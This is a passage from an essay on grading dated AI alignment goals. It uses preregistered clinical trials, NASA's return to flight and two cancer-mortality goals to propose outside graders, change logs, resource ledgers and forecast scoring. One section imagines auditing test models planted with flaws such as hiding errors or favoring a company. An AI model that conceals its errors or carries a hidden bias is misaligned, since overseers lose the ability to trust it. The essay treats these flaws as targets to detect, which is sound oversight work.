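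Lifland is skeptical of relying mainly on conditions for now. He supports giving governments the power to block dangerous models, but he expects disputes about their decisions because the science of risk assessment is still so weak. He prefers to control the pace mainly by limiting the compute that companies can use for AI research.

NASA's return to flight after the Columbia accident shows that an organization under pressure can also go ahead before a condition is met. The investigators listed 15 recommendations for NASA to carry out before it flew the shuttle again, and an outside task group judged its progress. In 2005 the group found that NASA had fully met only 12, and the other three included stopping the fuel tank from shedding dangerous debris. NASA launched anyway that July, after almost two and a half years without a shuttle flight, and a large piece of foam came off the tank during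 the ascent. The foam missed the shuttle, but NASA did not launch again for nearly a year.

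## Rules that keep a dated goal honest

When NASA launched the shuttle in 2005, everyone could see which recommendations it had not met, because the investigators had written them down and outsiders had checked its progress. Written requirements and outside checks can't make an organization wait, but they make it harder to claim that unfinished work is done. A laboratory with a dated alignment goal could adopt seven safeguards: a test fixed in advance, an outside grader, a change log, a resource ledger, protected research time, forecasts from reviewers, and a final report on the original goal. Each safeguard takes resources, and an organization can evade any one of them.

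### Tests fixed in advance

Medical researchers have tried choosing their tests in advance on a large scale. A clinical trial may measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and a dozen other things, so the researchers should name a primary outcome before it starts and judge the treatment by it. This guards against outcome switching, which means choosing a flattering measure afterward. A 1997 US law created a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers state their outcomes.

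*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by one institute of the NIH. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none were registered before publication, and 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. The 25 later trials were all registered before publication, and only 2 (8%) showed such a benefit. But 12 of those 25 showed a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If researchers had been free to present that measure as the main result, nearly half of the later trials could have looked successful.

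Kaplan and Irvin warned that their data could not show that registration caused the drop, and they considered other explanations. Ordinary heart care had improved, which may have left new treatments with less to add, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. The later treatments did not face tougher comparisons, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. Company sponsorship is also an unlikely explanation, because it would normally make results look better.

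Registration probably explains some of the drop in positive results among the heart trials, but nobody knows how much. Twelve of the 25 later trials had received funding before 1997, so their researchers could not have used the registry before they started. Registering late still makes it harder to switch outcomes, but only if researchers do it before they see the results. Very large trials also fail often. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024), only 33 of 120 such trials significantly favored the treatment on the primary outcome.

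A registered test does little good if nobody compares it with the published results. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that lets researchers change an outcome during a trial if they say so and explain why. *COMPare* found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the trials (87%). Many involved secondary outcomes, but in 13 trials the researchers did not report at least one primary outcome.

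The COMPare team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare the documents, but this took the team one to seven hours per trial. Both journals also said they lacked space for every planned outcome, yet researchers had added an average of 5.4 unplanned outcomes per trial without saying they were new.

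Researchers sometimes need to change a trial's planned outcomes. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* wrote that these outcomes can turn out to be wrong, and that specifying them in advance is "not an altar at which to worship." CONSORT already allowed such changes, and the COMPare team counted every declared change as correct reporting. The editors' argument supports changing outcomes openly, which the researchers in most of these trials had not done.

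### An invented alignment milestone

A laboratory could set a fixed test for alignment in a similar way. A hypothetical milestone might require auditors to find the planted flaws in at least 16 of 20 test models by a set date. One model might have learned to hide its errors, and another to favor a particular company. The auditors would have to name each flaw, not just say that something is wrong.

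Suppose the auditors' method finds each flaw with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of passing is the sum, for *k* from 16 to 20, of:

C(20, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*)

Here C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* models out of 20.

| Share of flaws the method finds | Chance of passing at 16 of 20 | Chance of passing at 14 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 25% |
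| 80% | 63% | 91% |
| 90% | 96% | 99.8% |

With a pass mark of 16 flaws, the test separates the weakest method from the strongest quite well. A method that finds 80% of flaws still passes nearly two times in three, so a pass does not prove that a method finds 90%. If the auditors find only 14 flaws and the laboratory then lowers the pass mark to 14, the weakest method becomes five times as likely to pass. The strongest method gains little, because it almost always passes at 16.

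Auditors could also do well by reporting every suspicion. To prevent this, the laboratory could mix in 20 clean models and allow false alarms on no more than two. A method that raises false alarms on 5% of clean models would stay within this limit 92% of the time, compared with 4% for a method that raises them on 30%. The extra requirement also makes the test more likely to fail a good method. A method that finds 90% of flaws and raises false alarms on 5% of clean models would pass both parts only 88% of the time.

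A supposedly clean model may also have a real flaw that nobody planted. The grader should investigate each apparent false alarm before counting it, or auditors will lose points for finding the kind of problem the laboratory most needs to know about.

Someone also has to hold the key, the list of which models have which flaws, and it should not be the auditors, their managers or anyone whose next product depends on the result. An outside grader could choose the flaws, assign them at random and keep the key. A separate team at the laboratory could train the models so that the weights could stay inside the company, but its members would have to avoid discussing the models with the auditors until the test was over. The grader could publish a hash of the key before the audit and the key itself afterward, so that anyone could check that it had not changed.

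The grader should also report every attempt. If the auditors can try five times with new sets of flawed models, even the method that finds 60% of flaws has a 23% chance of reaching 16 at least once. A perfect score would cover only the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant. Training 40 test models is expensive. Smaller models would cost less, but the results would reveal less about the models the laboratory plans to release.

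### Outside graders and change logs

A good grader needs to be independent of the result as well as of the researchers. The journals in the COMPare study were outside graders of a sort, and most did the job badly. They did not run the trials and they had the documents they needed, but a journal that corrects a trial report also admits that its own editors missed something.

A laboratory and its grader should agree in writing, before the work starts, on what evidence the grader will see and who decides what to publish. Otherwise the laboratory can withhold the most informative parts, as Anthropic did when it removed evidence from METR's assessment. Some secrecy is reasonable because details of a safety test can help attackers, but the grader should still be free to publish a verdict and say where missing evidence might have changed it.

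Graders make mistakes too. At least two people checked every trial for COMPare, and a senior academic then repeated the work. The team still misclassified two outcomes among the 756 discrepancies it identified. It learned of the errors because it had put all its data sheets online, where researchers and editors could challenge them.

A change log makes grading much easier. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps old versions of its entries, so the COMPare team could recover the outcomes planned before a trial began. This works only if there is one official version. For one trial, the team found three different sets of planned outcomes, all from the same period, in two registries and a protocol. The team also followed its own rule by disclosing in its paper that it had added two outcomes near the end of its study.

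A change log takes little work to keep, but recording a late change does not make it fair. Anthropic's log, for example, lets readers compare old and new wordings, but they still have to decide which one to grade. A laboratory could settle this in advance by promising that any change it makes after seeing the first results will apply only to the next goal.

### Two cancer goals for 2015

Two American organizations set cancer goals with the same deadline. One published a forecast along the way and a final report on the original goal, and the other seems to have gradually dropped its goal.

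In 1996 the American Cancer Society, a charity, challenged the country to cut the cancer death rate to half its 1990 level by 2015. According to MedPage Today's *Cancer Mortality* (2016), epidemiologists set this target by going through cancers one by one, and estimated that applying all existing medical knowledge would lower the rate by 40% and new discoveries could add another 10%. The challenge was therefore mostly a delivery goal, with a smaller discovery goal.

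*A midpoint assessment of the American Cancer Society challenge goal* (Byers, Barrera and colleagues, 2006) found that the cancer death rate had been falling by about 1% a year. If this continued, the rate in 2015 would be about 23% below its 1990 level. Reaching the goal of 50% would take "substantial breakthroughs" in early detection or treatment. The society did not change the goal. Its leaders attributed much of the expected shortfall to the 45 million Americans without health insurance, and it ran a $15 million campaign about the importance of insurance.

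*The American Cancer Society challenge goal to reduce US cancer mortality* (Byers, Wender and colleagues, 2016) reported a final drop of 26% in the death rate. The rate had fallen by 53% for prostate cancer and 45% for lung cancer among men, but by only 8% for lung cancer among women. For less common cancers, it had fallen by 13% among men and 17% among women. These breakdowns showed where doctors had used effective methods and where they still lacked them.

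The American Cancer Society (2016) called the result "a glass half full," which was generous because the country had missed the goal by almost half. But it reported the original 50% goal next to the 26% decline, so readers could judge for themselves. It also disclosed that the 2015 rate was an estimate based on the trend from 2010 to 2014. By 2023 the rate was 34% below its 1991 level, according to the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), so the country had still not reached the goal eight years after the deadline.

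The midpoint forecast was only three percentage points off after nine years. Extending a trend works well for something that changes as slowly as a national death rate, but it would predict breakthroughs poorly. For research goals, it makes more sense to ask outside experts for probabilities, as the NNSA did when it asked reviewers about fusion ignition in 2012. Asking costs little, but the experts should answer privately before they discuss the question, because people who depend on a program for grants may not want to be the first to doubt it. A forecast also does little good if the program's leaders can keep it to themselves.

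The National Cancer Institute (NCI), the federal agency for cancer research, had already missed one such goal. In 1986 it aimed to halve cancer mortality between 1980 and 2000, but the rate fell by 4%. In February 2003 its director, Andrew von Eschenbach, announced a much more ambitious goal of ending all suffering and death from cancer by 2015. That June he acknowledged that the institute had yet to develop measures of progress, according to the newsletter The Cancer Letter. In August he wrote in the institute's *Eliminating Suffering and Death from Cancer by 2015* (2003) that the goal was "not a promise."

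Two years later, he told the Senate that by 2015 no one who heard the words "You have cancer" would suffer or die from the disease, according to testimony reprinted in Goldberg (2006), *Alliteration And Prayer Were His Tools For Making Progress Possible For People*. He measured progress by the share of patients who survived. Researchers argued for using death rates instead, according to The Cancer Letter (2005). Survival rates can rise without anyone living longer, because doctors may find cancers earlier. Suppose a man will die of cancer at 70 whatever his doctors do. He counts as a five-year survivor if they find the cancer when he is 64, but not if they find it when he is 67.

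NCI seems never to have published a final report on this goal. Its officials gradually stopped talking about the date. In March 2006, Niederhuber's *Strategic Plan Focuses Research Efforts* introduced a plan for eliminating suffering and death from cancer but left out 2015 when describing the goal. By May, Goldberg reported, von Eschenbach no longer mentioned the goal in his speeches as head of the FDA.

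In a September interview with Goldberg and Goldberg (2006), *Niederhuber Favors Hands-On Management, Revives Old NCI Organizational Structure*, John Niederhuber, by then NCI's director, said he didn't think anyone really knew when the institute would reach the goal. Asked when NCI would take the goal off its website, he replied, "I think I've said what I want to say about this." Harold Varmus, a later director, said in a panel discussion published by Big Think that the claim "just has no reality."

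A year after the deadline, in MedPage Today's *Andrew von Eschenbach and the Cancer Cure* (2016), von Eschenbach said he had meant controlling cancer, not curing it, and had presented the idea badly. The American Cancer Society's final report on its own goal said that no organization had ever adopted von Eschenbach's goal. But in 2003 he had described it as a goal that NCI had "accepted as an Institute," according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Says Goal To End Suffering By 2015 Feasible*. A final report from NCI could have settled what the goal meant and whose it was.

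The White House's *The Biden Cancer Moonshot* (2025) describes a more recent federal goal of preventing more than 4 million cancer deaths by 2047. The goal is numerical, but to judge whether it was met, people will need to agree on how many would otherwise have died of cancer, and they should write that number down long before 2047.

A final report costs little compared with the research, but the people who set a goal have often left by the time the report is due. Von Eschenbach left NCI nine years before his deadline, and Superalignment's leaders left OpenAI three years before theirs. A laboratory could assign the report to an outside grader and set aside money for it at the start, so that it would not depend on whoever was in charge at the end.

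### Compute and research time

The National Cancer Institute's (NCI) goal also depended on funding it never received. In February 2006, von Eschenbach wrote in NCI's *Tough Choices, Continued Progress* that the institute had expected growing resources when it announced the goal, but "that expectation has changed." He still described the institute as on course and kept the date.

The laboratory would keep a resource ledger for each goal. Each quarter, it would record the compute and staff it had promised, what it had provided and what the team had used, so that any gap would show as it opened. OpenAI could have used such a ledger to settle the argument over its 20% compute pledge to the Superalignment team, or avoided the argument by defining the figure in writing.

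Laboratories have commercial reasons to keep their total compute secret, but they could show an auditor the full figures and publish only percentages. Relabeling would be harder to prevent. A laboratory could call routine product testing "alignment" and report more alignment compute without doing more research. The auditor would need a definition of alignment work written in advance, and would have to check a sample of jobs against it.

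The ledger should also cover researchers' time, since a team with plenty of compute can still spend its days preparing demonstrations. The best evidence for protecting research time comes from Carnegie Mellon's slow vehicle and the HHMI scientists, though both groups also had other advantages. Protecting that time means more demonstrations will fail. In the earlier model of divided effort, reserving 70 of the 100 days for research would lower the chance of passing from 90% to 78% for the team that valued passing at 200.

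Managers will be most tempted to borrow the protected researchers just before a deadline. Giving the researchers their own budget and supervisor, as DARPA did with Carnegie Mellon, makes this harder. But researchers who work too far from everyone else may produce results that nobody uses, so some of them should spend time helping others apply their work.

### A date, a condition or a budget

Sometimes a laboratory should not promise a result by a date. It could instead make a decision depend on a condition, or commit a budget without promising particular findings.

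A deadline makes the most sense when planners know the remaining steps, or when an outside event determines when people will need the result. The American Cancer Society could have split its goal this way, with a 2015 deadline for the 40% reduction from applying existing knowledge and a research budget for the other 10%.

A budget suits a discovery goal better than a deadline does, because a missed deadline is weak evidence that the program was run badly. Suppose a team has a 20% chance each year of making the discovery it needs. Its chance of succeeding within four years is 59% (1 − 0.8⁴), so even a perfectly run program would miss a four-year deadline 41% of the time. Outsiders could learn more by checking whether the team had received its promised compute. But a team can spend its whole budget without learning much, so funders still need to review the work from time to time.

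A condition is better for decisions that could do serious harm if a laboratory made them too early, such as releasing a model or letting it do research with little supervision. The laboratory could promise not to release a model until its auditing method had passed the 16-of-20 test. But a condition needs a test that people trust and a grader who can refuse to sign off. It also gives nobody a reason to start work, so the laboratory would have to fund the research as well.

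For a goal like Superalignment's, OpenAI could have guaranteed a fixed amount of compute in each of the four years and made the release of much more capable models depend on test results. It would have set dates only for annual reports on what the researchers had learned. A program that has already announced a date for its result should consider switching to this arrangement when reviewers think it has little chance of success and nobody can list the remaining steps. When the date arrives, it should still assess whether it met the original goal.

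### Easy goals and silence

A serious objection to strict grading is that AI laboratories set most of their safety goals voluntarily, so it could lead them to announce only goals they are sure to reach, or none at all. When the COMPare team held the *New England Journal of Medicine* to the CONSORT standard, its editors answered that they had never required authors to comply with it, although the journal was listed as endorsing it. A laboratory could likewise decide that public goals were not worth the trouble.

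The American Cancer Society (2019) reported that the country had missed the society's first goal and set a new one, to cut the cancer death rate by 40% between 2015 and 2035. It based this number on college graduates, whose cancer death rate had been falling by 2.6% a year, compared with 1.5% for the whole population. If the national rate fell as fast as the graduates' from 2020, it would be 38.3% below its 2015 level in 2035. The society estimated that bringing smoking, diet, screening and other factors to the graduates' levels would achieve about half of the goal.

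This was not an easy goal. Cutting the rate by 40% in 20 years requires a fall of about 2.5% a year, only slightly less than the 2.7% a year that the first goal required. Between 1990 and 2015, the rate had fallen by about 1.2% a year. But the society had less to lose from a miss than an AI company does, because it has no competitors waiting to exploit one and could share the blame with the whole country, which it had challenged to meet the goal.

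One way to reduce that risk is to grade laboratories on their forecasts as well as their results. Suppose a laboratory announces ten difficult goals and gives each a 40% chance of success. If it meets four, it has done as well as it said it would, and nobody can fairly call the other six broken promises. Graders could use the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts in which lower is better:

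score = (forecast probability − result)²

A forecast's score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the laboratory met the goal and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is 40%, a laboratory that says so will average 0.24, while one that claims 90% will average 0.49. A laboratory therefore scores better by being honest about how hard a goal is.

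Scoring a laboratory's forecasts doesn't stop it from choosing easy goals, because a 99% forecast for a trivial goal will usually earn a nearly perfect score. Outside reviewers should therefore also estimate each goal's chance of success and say how much the goal matters. Readers could then distinguish a laboratory that met three goals reviewers had considered almost certain from one that met a single goal they had thought unlikely.

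Grading can do little about a laboratory that sets no goals. Customers, investors or governments would have to ask for goals, and they would get better ones if they did not punish every honest miss. But some goals are too ambitious to be useful. The American Cancer Society concluded that the best ones lie between what would happen anyway and challenges so unrealistic that they "tend to paralyze us." The biologist Paul Nurse thought NCI's goal damaged public trust in science, according to The Cancer Letter's *Nobelist Paul Nurse*. The goal also failed to bring the institute the growing budgets von Eschenbach had expected. Cancer research would probably have lost very little if the prospect of strict grading had persuaded him to promise less.
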